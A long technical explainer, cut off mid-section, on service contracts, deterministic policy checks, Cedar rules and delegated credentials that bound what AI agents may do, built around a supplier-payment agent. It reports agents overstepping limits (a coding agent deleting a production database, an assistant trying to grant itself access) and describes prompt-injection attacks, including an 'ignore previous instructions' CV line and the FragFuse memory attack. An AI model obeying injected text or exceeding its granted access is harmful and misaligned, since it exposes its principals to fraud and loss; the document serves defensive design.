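# Service contracts and permission boundaries for AI agents: limiting what an agent may observe, draft, finalise or alter

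## What a permission boundary is and why it sits outside the model

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. The tools are software operations, such as looking up a record, sending an email or creating a payment order. A permission boundary is software outside the model that checks each call and allows only those that a service contract permits. The service contract is a written, machine-readable statement of what the agent may do for a given job, under which limits and until when. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

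Language models only produce text. When a task needs a tool, the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names an operation and gives its arguments. Other software then runs the operation. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in a coding agent. The program around the model executes each call and appends the output to the prompt, and the model continues from the longer prompt until it writes a message to the user instead of another request. Everything the model receives at a given step is its context, which includes tool results alongside the original instructions.

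A call that the model has written is only text, and a program can discard it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents in shared data systems, uses the term "execution boundary" for the line between the model's decision and the resulting action, and treats it as the only place where enforcement is possible. That is true if the boundary includes checks by the receiving system, such as a bank rejecting an order above its client's limit, since these also happen after the model has finished.

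### Four powers, and an agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a company gives an agent the job of paying suppliers' bills. The agent may read invoices and purchase orders, and it may prepare payments of up to 5,000 euros each and 20,000 euros a day. It may not release a payment or change a supplier's bank details. These clauses separately limit what the agent may observe, draft, finalise and alter.

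| Power | Meaning | What a mistake costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | To receive data into the model's context | The data can leak through anything the agent writes later |
| Draft | To prepare an action or document that has no effect until something else releases it | Somebody's time in catching it |
| Finalise | To commit a prepared action so that it takes effect | Money leaves the account |
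| Alter | To change existing records, systems or the rules that bind the agent | Later payments go astray, including those that people release |

A manager who says an agent "has access to the accounting system" might mean that it can observe, draft, finalise or alter records, or any combination of these. An agent that can finalise payments can lose the company 5,000 euros in one wrong payment. An agent that can edit bank details can divert next month's rent to a stranger without making a payment itself, because a person will release the rent to the new account number, unaware that it is wrong. The distinction operating systems have long made between permission to read and permission to write is too coarse here, because drafting, finalising and altering are all forms of writing.

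Recent work on agents makes finer distinctions. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026) separates selecting an action from authorising it, executing it and recovering from it, so a model can write a complete plan without controlling any of the later steps. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) uses the example of a payment to distinguish an agent's ability to request it from the authority to execute it. *SecureClaw* (2026) implements this distinction in software, where the agent can request an action with outside effects but cannot commit it directly.

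*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which each field of a proposed action has its own authority requirement. In the accounts-payable agent's payment order, the amount may reasonably come from the invoice, but the account number should come from the company's supplier register, since anyone can print an account number on an invoice. The risk of giving an agent access also depends on circumstances. In presenting a specification for agent controls, Microsoft gives the example of a stored login for the chat service Slack, which is harmless while the agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

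Companies could manage with coarser permissions for human clerks, because a clerk whose login can release payments will often refrain if the sum looks odd, the boss would object or the clerk's job is at stake. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) sorts such workplace controls by whether they carry over to software. Separation of duties can become an independent approval, and an office procedure can become a rule that a machine checks. Career incentives and professional responsibility have no straightforward equivalent, and an organisation cannot assume that an agent will notice an exceptional case and hold back. The contract therefore has to state many limits that companies did not need to build into a clerk's login.

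### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a boundary

The easiest way to limit the agent is to write rules into its prompt, such as never preparing a payment above 5,000 euros or never touching bank details. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please policy enforcement". These instructions guide the model towards compliant calls, but only the model applies them, and it does so while also processing the task, the invoice and whatever else is in its context. The same prompt can also lead to a compliant call one time and a forbidden one the next, because software normally draws each next word at random from the model's weighted list of candidates.

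This can go wrong even without an attacker. Baracaldo notes that a missing file or an error page can be enough to prompt an agent to explore without authorisation, and she opens with the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing.

Attackers add a second problem, prompt injection, which is text in data the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. An invoice can carry such a line just as easily. The better attacks have become subtler. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email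 from 2025 that reads like a colleague's follow-up on restructuring plans. It mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to an outside "compliance" system. In tests against ChatGPT, the attack worked half the time. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

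SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass commands and data separately so that the database never runs data as commands. David C argues that a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them.

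*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) formalises this as a theorem. If trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in one stream of tokens, and nothing outside the model verifies where each piece came from, then an attacker can write text that has a non-zero probability of making the model treat data as a command. The paper sketches the argument that any test the model has learned must rely on the content of the text, which the attacker controls. A second model used as a guard has the same weakness if it reads the same stream.

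The theorem shows only that the rate is non-zero, not how high it is, and training does lower it. Most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of fail because the model refuses. But according to Bhattarai and Vu, even a perfectly aligned model, one whose goals match its principal's, cannot verify who wrote a given line, because its input does not contain that information. Rare errors also add up. An agent that reads 3,000 invoices a month and goes wrong on one in a thousand breaks its limits three times a month, and an attacker can keep trying until an invoice works.

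### What a deterministic check settles

A deterministic check is a decision by ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same call, rules and recorded state. The policy engine is the program that makes this decision. It compares a proposed tool call with the rules and returns allow, deny or hold, where hold means the call waits for an outside decision. All tool calls pass through the gateway, which enforces the engine's result.

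Suppose the accounts-payable agent has prepared payments worth 16,500 euros by three in the afternoon and now proposes another of 4,200. The payment is under 5,000, but it would bring the day's total to 20,700, so the engine denies the call. It will keep denying the call that day whatever reasons the agent gives, because those reasons are not among the engine's inputs. The same call would have passed at nine in the morning, when the recorded total was zero. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar, a policy language, leaves out loops and stateful operations to keep its rules easy to analyse. An engine of this kind therefore needs another component to keep the total and supply it with each request.

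Bhattarai and Vu describe the sequence as propose, decide, execute. They start from a finite list of action types and a function that takes an action, its parameters and its context (such as whose session it is) and returns allow or deny. They prove that no sequence of model outputs can bring about an action that is off the list or that the function denies, provided that the function is deterministic and correctly implemented, it contains no language model, and every call passes through it. This conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions, and the hard part is meeting them. The theorem is still useful because, once they are met, the wording of a malicious invoice has no bearing on whether a payment of 6,000 euros goes through.

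It also lets the company work out its worst case. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could gain direct use of every tool the model can call. An attacker who fully controlled the accounts-payable agent could read invoices and purchase orders and add up to 20,000 euros of bogus drafts a day to the payment queue, but could not move any money unless whoever releases payments approved a draft.

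The check determines whether a call runs, but it does not control what the agent proposes or how good its drafts are. An agent can stay within every limit and still misread 480 euros as 4,800, pay the same invoice twice or accept a forged one as genuine. Bhattarai and Vu therefore claim only "authorization security", meaning that forbidden actions do not run. They distinguish this from overall safety, because a user with the right to send email can still send a harmful message.

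Not every rule can take this form. Baracaldo sorts policies by how concretely they are defined and how firmly a mechanism can enforce them. Code can enforce a concrete rule such as "No payment above 5,000 euros", but only a model or a person can apply a vague one such as "Be wary of unusual invoices", and either will make errors. She objects to developers leaving concrete, enforceable rules to the model.

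Firm limits also block some legitimate actions. A valid invoice for 5,200 euros will not get through, and someone must deal with it by hand. Bhattarai and Vu propose that a well-built gate should wrongly block fewer than 5 per cent of legitimate actions and have a median decision time of less than 50 milliseconds. They set these as targets for future tests and report no measurements against them.

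### Four principles from 1975

The reasoning behind such boundaries is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on multi-user computers, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, begins with an airline example. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Saltzer and Schroeder then give eight design principles, which they offer as warnings rather than absolute rules. Four of them apply directly to AI agents.

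Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies to an honest agent as much as to a hijacked one. For example, the accounting software may well have a function for editing the supplier register, but the accounts-payable agent should not have access to it because it does not need it.

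Under default deny, the system refuses a call unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this "fail-safe defaults", credit it to E. Glaser in 1965, and argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If the company forgets to permit something the agent needs, the agent gets stuck and somebody notices within the day. If the company lists forbidden actions instead and forgets one, the agent can keep taking that action for months before anyone notices. The second mistake is easy to make with agents, because a software update can add a tool that nobody had in mind when writing the list.

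Complete mediation requires every relevant call to pass through the check. Saltzer and Schroeder extend this to start-up, recovery and maintenance, and they distrust any scheme that saves time by reusing an earlier answer, since the authority may have changed. AWS, which sells such a gateway, argues for placing the check outside both the agent and the tools because security logic scattered across many tools becomes hard to audit. Its gateway covers "all tool traffic routed through the Gateway", so the customer has to ensure that the traffic goes that way. If the accounts-payable agent can also run shell commands on a machine that stores the accounting password, it can make a payment without going through the gateway.

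Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. When different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. The accounts-payable contract applies this principle by letting the agent prepare a payment but leaving its release to someone else. The separation gives little protection if the holder of one key can copy the other. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar problem with file access. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could read a certain file, one must ask whether he has access to it, whether he can change the list of those who have access, and whether he can change who may change that list. The same questions apply to the accounts-payable agent's 5,000-euro limit and to the settings that name who may release a payment.

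## Writing the contract: from a job description to rules a machine can check

The accounts-payable agent's mandate is so far a few sentences of English. A gateway running ordinary code cannot apply them, because "pay suppliers' bills" does not specify which operations and arguments are acceptable. Somebody has to translate the job description into rules, and in doing so decides many things that the manager who wrote the description never thought about.

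### What goes into the contract

Three proposals from 2026 set out what a contract should contain. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) defines it as a tuple of seven parts, which are inputs (I), outputs (O), skills (S), resources (R), time (T), success criteria (Φ) and termination conditions (Ψ). *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) uses five parts, which are context (C), input (I), acceptable outcomes (A), a verdict procedure (V) and an operating envelope of limits (G). *AI Agents in Action* (World Economic Forum, 2026) provides a form with seven sections, A to G, called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile.

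| Entry | Accounts-payable agent | Ye and Tan | Song | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prepare payments for suppliers' bills | Implied by I and O | Business outcome | Section A |
| Permitted actions | Read invoices and purchase orders, prepare payments | S | "Must" and "must not" rules | Section C |
| Data in scope | One company's open invoices and orders | I | C, the required evidence | Section B |
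| Argument limits | 5,000 euros a payment | No field | "Must not" rules | Section C |
| Budgets | 20,000 euros a day | R | G | Section C |
| Duration | Until 31 December | T | Version and status only | Section G, review dates |
| Conditions that need a person | Invoice without a purchase order | Only as a success criterion | "Escalate" rules | Section C, with a named approver |
| What counts as done | Every open invoice has a draft or a recorded reason for having none | Φ | A and V | Section E, for release only |

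The gaps in the table come from the different problems these proposals address. Ye and Tan are worried about runaway consumption. They open with an engineering team whose agents were stuck for eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of 47,000 dollars. Their contract therefore gives each resource i (model tokens, searches, money) a budget b_i, requires that consumption c_i(t) stay at or below b_i, and ends as soon as any budget runs out. These budgets limit total consumption but not individual payments, so an agent with only a daily budget of 20,000 euros could spend it all on one invoice.

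In their test of success, each condition φ_i has a weight w_i, and the contract counts as fulfilled when the weights of the conditions that hold add up to at least a threshold θ. Suppose "every invoice handled" weighs 0.6, "no invoice paid twice" weighs 0.4 and θ is 0.6. An agent that handles every invoice then fulfils its contract even if it pays some of them twice. Anything that must always hold therefore belongs among the limits.

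Song pays more attention to missing information. For example, before preparing a payment, an agent searches for earlier payments of the same invoice. The search can return an empty list either because there are none or because it timed out, and an agent that confuses the two may pay the bill twice. Song's contract labels each piece of required evidence as resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. If any required evidence is unresolved, the agent may only abstain or escalate to a person, and must name what is missing. Tests and gateway settings cite each rule by a permanent number, so an engineer who changes a rule can find everything that depends on it. The idea is sensible but unproven, because Song illustrates it with two case studies and acknowledges that neither is a controlled experiment.

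The World Economic Forum's profile is a document for people to sign. It sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and includes a register of consequential events, such as those with legal or financial effects, with a checkpoint and an approver for each. Its most useful feature is that Section D is complete only when every limit in Section C has a technical enforcement point, so someone has to go through the mandate and identify the program that will stop the agent at each limit. The Forum wants the profile to become machine-readable code eventually, but for now engineers have to write the rules from it.

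A company can also give the contract to the model as text, so that the agent makes fewer calls that the gateway will deny. Liu (2026), in *Contractual Skills*, rewrote eight public skill files (instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task) under contract headings such as permissions, evidence and handoff. Across 1,152 outputs, the rate of critical errors fell from 8.3 to 1.3 per cent, though the two models that scored the outputs had also written some of them. In a separate test, a plain file with similar information and no contract headings did almost as well, so the content probably matters more than the format. Liu does not regard such files as a substitute for enforcing the contract at the tools.

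### A sentence of scope, taken apart

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) shows how much a short brief leaves unspecified, using the example of a penetration test, an authorised attack on a client's systems to find weaknesses. The agent is to test all subdomains of example.com. It may send at most 10,000 requests, and only GET and HEAD requests, which fetch a web page or its headers. It may not access local files or start programs, and it may send its reports only to the operator's dashboard.

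This is more precise than most job descriptions, but the first clause alone still raises at least five questions. The contract settles them partly through a compiler, a program that turns the pattern "*.example.com" into a list of network addresses and ports.

| What "all subdomains" leaves open | How the contract settles it |
|---|---|
| A subdomain is an alias for a machine that belongs to a content-delivery company | The compiler follows aliases under a policy fixed in advance |
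| A subdomain points to a private address on an internal network | The compiler rejects the address unless the author has listed it |
| A name starts pointing to a different machine during the test | The list stays fixed for a set period, and a changed address needs a fresh compilation |
| A page in scope redirects to another domain | The first request passes, but the next one has to pass on its own destination |
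| A page needs scripts or images from other domains | Those hosts are out of scope unless the author adds them, preferably under tighter rules |

The other clauses also need decisions. Fetching one page involves looking up a domain name, opening a connection and encrypting it, so David and colleagues count the whole exchange as one event. The budget counts the requests actually sent, even if the agent's own tally differs. "No local files" rules out both reading and writing, so an agent that needs a cached file must have a separate rule allowing it.

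The result is a set of predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false of a given event. After a history of earlier events e_1 to e_n, a new event e may go ahead only if it passes five checks:

1. Its target is in scope: S(target(e)) holds.
2. Its type and parameters are on the allowed list, here GET and HEAD over TCP.
3. They are not on the forbidden list, here all file access and program execution.
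4. For every budgeted resource r, cost_r(e) + Σ cost_r(e_j) ≤ B(r), where the sum runs over the earlier events. Here each request costs 1 and B is 10,000.
5. Every data flow that the event declares goes to an authorised destination, here vulnerability reports to the dashboard.

If a malicious page causes the agent to try to send its findings to evil.com, the request fails the first check. A POST request to log in fails the second.

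This version of the contract cannot enforce some of the client's wishes. The recorded event includes the host, port and method but not the path, so the contract cannot express "stay away from the admin pages". A GET request that makes a badly built website delete something would pass. So would stolen data hidden inside a permitted request, because the fifth check relies on what the tool layer declares and does not inspect the content. The core contract also has no field for the dates of the engagement. A contract can limit only what its record of events contains, so its author should decide what to record before writing any rules.

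### The accounts-payable mandate as rules

The supplier mandate needs the same treatment. "Up to 5,000 euros each and 20,000 euros a day" sounds exact, but it leaves these points open:

- **Up to.** Does exactly 5,000 pass? Even formal definitions can slip here. Ye and Tan allow consumption equal to the budget in one place and mark the contract as violated at that same value in another.
- **Each.** The agent could split a 9,000-euro invoice into two payments of 4,500. The company therefore applies the limit to everything the agent prepares against one invoice.
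- **Euros.** A limit of 5,000 means something else in Swiss francs or yen. A negative amount, as on a credit note, would reduce the day's total and make room for more payments.
- **A day.** With a limit per calendar day, the agent can prepare 20,000 euros' worth at ten to midnight and the same again twenty minutes later. The company accepts this, since a person still releases the money.
- **Drafts that somebody rejects.** If they stop counting towards the total, a hijacked agent can keep refilling the queue. The company counts them.
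- **A supplier's bank details.** Creating a second record for the same supplier has much the same effect as editing the first, so the ban has to cover both.

In the policy language Cedar, the answers might look like this, with amounts in cents:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts-payable",
  action == Action::"preparePayment",
  resource is Invoice
)
when {
  context.currency == "EUR" &&
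  context.amount > 0 &&
  resource.alreadyPrepared + context.amount <= 500000 &&
  context.preparedToday + context.amount <= 2000000 &&
  context.account == resource.supplier.account
};

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"accounts-payable",
  action in [Action::"releasePayment",
             Action::"createSupplier",
             Action::"editSupplier"],
  resource
);
```

Cedar allows a request when at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. At first the forbid rule changes nothing, because no permit covers those three actions and default deny would refuse them anyway. It becomes useful if a colleague later adds a broad permit for "all finance agents" and forgets that this agent is one of them.

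### Clauses that code cannot decide

Code can check amounts, recipients, operations and times because they are all in the call or in the company's records. If the manager adds that the agent should pay only reasonable charges, read only relevant documents and act in the company's interest, code can't check those rules in the same way. A payment order, for example, has no field that shows whether a charge is reasonable.

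Under Baracaldo's scheme, only a model or a person can check clauses as vague as these. But many policies mix a strict part with a vague one. In her content moderation example, code can apply a list of forbidden words while a trained classifier looks for hateful speech, and a company may well want both. Contract writers can treat a vague clause the same way, extracting whatever part can be strict and then deciding what to do with the rest.

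For "reasonable", the strict part might be a proxy rule that the invoiced price must be within 5 per cent of the purchase order. For "relevant", it might be a rule that a document must carry the same supplier number as the invoice. Proxies produce both false alarms and misses. The price rule stops a legitimate fuel surcharge of 6 per cent and lets through an inflated price that matches an inflated order. But it makes the same mistakes every time, so the company can count them and adjust the 5 per cent limit.

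A model can judge some of what is left, such as whether an unexplained "handling fee" looks normal for this supplier. Song's verdict procedure combines code assertions with a model that grades against a written rubric, and a run passes only if both parts pass. An inconclusive grade on a safety rule counts as a failure. But attackers can target these judges. Baracaldo describes FragFuse, which splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and scatters them among harmless text in an agent's long-term memory. It defeated all three model-based guard systems its developers tried it on. It is safer to let the judge block calls that the strict rules allow, but never allow calls that they deny. Then, if an attacker fools the judge, the company is no worse protected than it would be without one.

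The remaining cases go to a person. These include most questions of whether an action is "in the company's interest", because the answer depends on the action's purpose, and David and colleagues point out that an honest agent and a hijacked one can produce identical sequences of events. The condition for involving a person should itself be strict, such as "Hold any invoice without a purchase order". A rule like "Hold unusual invoices" lets a model decide when anyone reviews its work.

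### Letting a model write the policy

Few accountants can write Cedar, but a language model can write it for them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* announced a preview of this feature in December 2025. The user describes a rule in plain English, and the system generates candidate policies and checks them against the tool definitions. It uses automated reasoning to flag descriptions that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. The sample policy lets users with the refund agent role process refunds below $200. AWS says the output matches the user's intent, but its announcement gives no accuracy figures.

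Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave models 375 written requirements and had each model write one Cedar policy per requirement, without feedback. They then used formal analysis to check whether each policy allowed everything it should and nothing it should not. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.9 per cent of cases but a correct policy in only 33.6 per cent. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time but a correct policy in only 30.7 per cent of cases. On average, the failed policies still passed more than half of their individual checks, so a reviewer would find much in them that looked right.

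For example, one requirement lets a finance manager make payments only in business hours, and only if the invoice has been approved or the manager is on the corporate network. With H for business hours, A for an approved invoice and N for the corporate network, the requirement is H ∧ (A ∨ N). A natural draft puts the network exception in its own permit rule, which gives (H ∧ A) ∨ N. Both versions are valid Cedar, but the second lets a manager on the corporate network make a payment at ten in the evening, which the requirement forbids.

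These figures come from a hard test. The scenarios deliberately combine exceptions, thresholds and separation of duties, and a single refund limit would presumably be easier to get right. A model also normally gets more than one attempt. Fine-tuning on verified examples helps, but not enough to rely on. After it, two small open models reached 46.9 and 48.0 per cent on test cases built from the same templates as their training data.

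*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) got a better result by changing the procedure. A model breaks the requirements into small statements, each tied to its source sentence, and a reviewer approves or rejects them one at a time. Software then uses the approved statements to calculate floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. The model writes the policy only after these are set. A checker compares the policy with the floors and ceilings and sends each failure back to the model, with an example request where it can find one, until the policy fits.

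On 200 cases with an independent reference policy, this procedure produced an equivalent policy in 89 per cent, against 66 per cent when the same model wrote the policy directly. In a second test, on 316 requests based on requirements documents from healthcare, education and conference management, it could express and correctly decide 268, against 109 for direct generation. The reviewer may be another model, which is cheaper but less independent, and this makes the review less valuable. For a payment mandate, a person who knows the job should read the statements, which are few and much easier to judge than finished code.

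### What automated analysis can find

The checker in AutoCedar translates policies into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether any possible request would break a given condition, which test cases alone can't establish. This can expose a permit that never applies because its conditions contradict each other, such as amounts both above 5,000 and below 200, or a permit that a forbid rule always overrides. The checker can also determine whether a new version of the policy allows any request that the old one did not, and can usually give an example of such a request. That comparison is worth running after every edit.

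Analysis can also find conflicts between rules, but someone still has to decide which rule should win. In Cedar, the forbid rule always wins. Baracaldo describes an agent that is barred from sending email by one policy but required by another to alert an emergency contact if a user is at risk of self-harm. Letting the ban win is consistent, but the user could die. Hospitals handle similar conflicts with "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open a chart she normally can't. Vatsa and colleagues send conflicts between requirements back for review, so that Cedar doesn't settle them unnoticed.

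An agent may have to follow a company-wide policy as well as the contract for one job. David and colleagues combine two contracts by allowing only what both allow, forbidding what either forbids and taking the smaller of each pair of budgets. They prove that any run which satisfies the combined contract satisfies both originals, provided that the two measure costs in the same way. If one daily limit includes value-added tax and the other does not, the smaller number may not be the stricter limit.

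Analysing a policy on its own cannot show that it is the wrong policy. Vatsa and colleagues contrast this with memory errors. A program that writes outside its allotted memory is faulty whatever its purpose, whereas one user reading another's record is a fault only if somebody meant to prevent it. The checker therefore needs a second statement of what the company wants, and that statement can also be wrong. In their example, a musician lets band members download her new album. If the vocabulary for the rules records "band member" only as a role, members of every band on the site can download it, and no later check will catch the error, because all of them use the same vocabulary. The accounts-payable contract could fail in the same way if its rule required only that the account number appear in the supplier register. The agent could then pay one supplier's invoice into another supplier's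 account. The Cedar rule above avoids this by comparing the number with the account of the supplier on that invoice.

AutoCedar builds checks only for actions that the requirements document mentions, so it also misses mistaken permissions for any other action. If the document omits editing suppliers, a final policy that permits it by mistake would pass verification.

Testing the policy on real work catches some of these mistakes. AWS lets customers run a policy in a mode that only logs its decisions, so the company can see what the policy would have denied before enforcing it. Rules that are too strict soon show up as denials for ordinary invoices, but a rule that is too loose is found only if, during the trial, it allows a call it should have denied and somebody notices.

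## Whose authority the agent carries: identity, credentials and delegation

The contract describes what the accounts-payable agent may do, but the accounting system never reads it. Each call to the system carries a credential (a password, key or token), and the system allows whatever the holder of that credential may do. Suppose the company saves some setup by giving the agent the login of a senior clerk, who can also release payments and edit supplier records. Only the gateway then stops the agent from doing either. If a gateway rule is too loose, or the agent finds a way around the gateway, the accounting system will accept the call because it carries the clerk's login.

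### What comes with a borrowed login

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly hand their own credentials to agents. This gets an agent working quickly, but a clerk's login covers everything in her job, and often access left over from earlier jobs, while the agent needs only a small part of that. The agent may also be more likely than the clerk to use the extra access. NIST warns that agents can unpredictably try several routes to a goal, and may pick up forgotten credentials that take them beyond their own permissions.

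The company's records also become ambiguous. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes that a log may show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether she did it, the agent did it for her, or the agent took an unexpected route there. If a payment goes wrong, the clerk may be unable to prove that she didn't make it. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* quotes Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, as telling a conference in October 2026, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

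An API key is a fixed string of characters that a program sends to gain access to a service. It typically gives broad access to the service's functions, and it works for anyone who has a copy. NIST notes that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent may well find them.

### The confused deputy

Excess authority is dangerous even when a program does what its programmer intended. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true story" of a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, SYSX, so its operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but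 the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse all writes to SYSX, because some users may have a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added a sensitive file. The underlying problem is that the compiler has authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who runs it, and can't indicate which one it is using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

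Hardy's solution is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file.

A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges steers it into using them on their behalf. An agent with a clerk's login fits this description closely. A supplier has no rights in the accounting system, but the text of its invoice influences how the agent uses its own many rights there. The agent is also easier to misuse than the compiler at Tymshare, whose user could choose only a file name, because a prompt injection can also affect the choice of operation.

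### A request for dashboard access

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, starts with a test of a company assistant built to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. The assistant tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request, though no attacker was involved. Vuppala then uses an invented employee, Emily, to show how a company can make such an attempt fail. Emily asks the assistant for view access to a usage dashboard for a customer called Acme.

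1. Emily's sign-in establishes who is asking, and a trusted link maps it to her account in the analytics application. It doesn't settle what the agent may do for her.
2. The agent looks for the dashboard in a catalogue that shows only what Emily may discover, and asks her to choose if two match. From then on the workflow uses system identifiers, since display names can change.
3. A policy check confirms that Emily is assigned to Acme and may request viewing access. The agent shows her the exact request and she confirms it. The workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
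4. The request system compares the submission with this record, verifies the caller and accepts the request once. If its reply gets lost and the agent sends the same request again, the system returns the original tracking number and creates no second request.
5. If the agent doesn't use the authority, it expires. Another dashboard or a higher access level needs a fresh confirmation.

While the request is pending, Emily tells the agent to just give her access. The agent tries, but the application refuses because the agent's connection can only check permissions. A separate provisioning service holds the credential that can change them. Once the designated approver agrees, that service takes the details from the workflow record and ignores anything the agent says about them. It also checks that Emily is still eligible, since she may have moved off the Acme account.

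Vuppala recommends running the request three times before launch: once with approval, once with the agent trying to grant access directly, and once with a timeout after submission. All three runs start from the same valid sign-in, but only the approver's decision should change what Emily can see.

This works only if the application can tell the agent's calls from an administrator's, which it can't do if they share an admin account. Emily also has to confirm each time. That is acceptable for an occasional request, but an accounts-payable agent may handle 3,000 invoices a month, and confirming each draft in advance would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save. That agent's contract has to grant a class of actions, and software has to derive the narrow authority for each call.

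### What the building blocks can express

Existing standards cover much of this. OAuth 2.0 lets one system issue a token that gives a program limited access to another, so nobody has to hand over a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, relies on it too. Emily's request could travel with a token like this:

```
{
  "sub": "emily",
  "act": { "sub": "access-assistant" },
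  "exp": 1793880000,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "access_request",
    "actions": ["submit"],
    "identifier": "acme-usage-dashboard",
    "privileges": ["view"]
  }]
}
```

The field `sub` identifies the person the agent acts for, `act` identifies the agent, and `exp` gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. Token Exchange, an OAuth extension, lets the agent obtain a token containing both identities. The last block uses another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, to specify one action on one resource.

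| Building block | What it can express | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identity | Which agent is calling | What the agent may do, or for whom |
| OAuth scope | A class of operations, such as "write payments" | Usually no amount, supplier or invoice |
| Token Exchange | That the agent is acting for Emily | Whether Emily may delegate this task |
| Rich Authorization Requests | One action on one resource | Whether the organisation should allow it |
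| Short lifetime | When the authority ends | What the agent does before then |
| Revocation | That the authority ends early | Anything about calls already made |

A scope called "write payments" may cover both preparing and releasing a payment, but the accounts-payable contract depends on keeping the two separate. Rich Authorization Requests can preserve that distinction, but the receiving system has to enforce the details in the token. If the accounting software doesn't compare the amount in the token with the amount in the call, the agent can use a token that authorises 400 euros to prepare a payment of 4,000 euros.

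Revocation works best with short token lifetimes, which limit the harm when a system checks only a token's signature and expiry and so keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires. Neither measure prevents theft, and an ordinary bearer token works for whoever presents it. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the caller to prove that it also holds a secret key, so a copied token doesn't work without the key.

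Official guidance is still being developed. In a draft NIST concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict at deployment. The paper drew more than 600 responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, and in October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles.

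According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. To prevent confused deputy problems, an organisation has to combine delegation, least privilege, a policy separate from the agent and deterministic access decisions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It has not yet published its practice guide, which is to include worked example systems.

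### AgentCap: a token for each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply Hardy's capabilities to individual tool calls. Before each call, the agent submits a request to the policy engine with a declared intent, such as `pay_bill`. If the policy allows the call, the engine issues a signed token:

τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩

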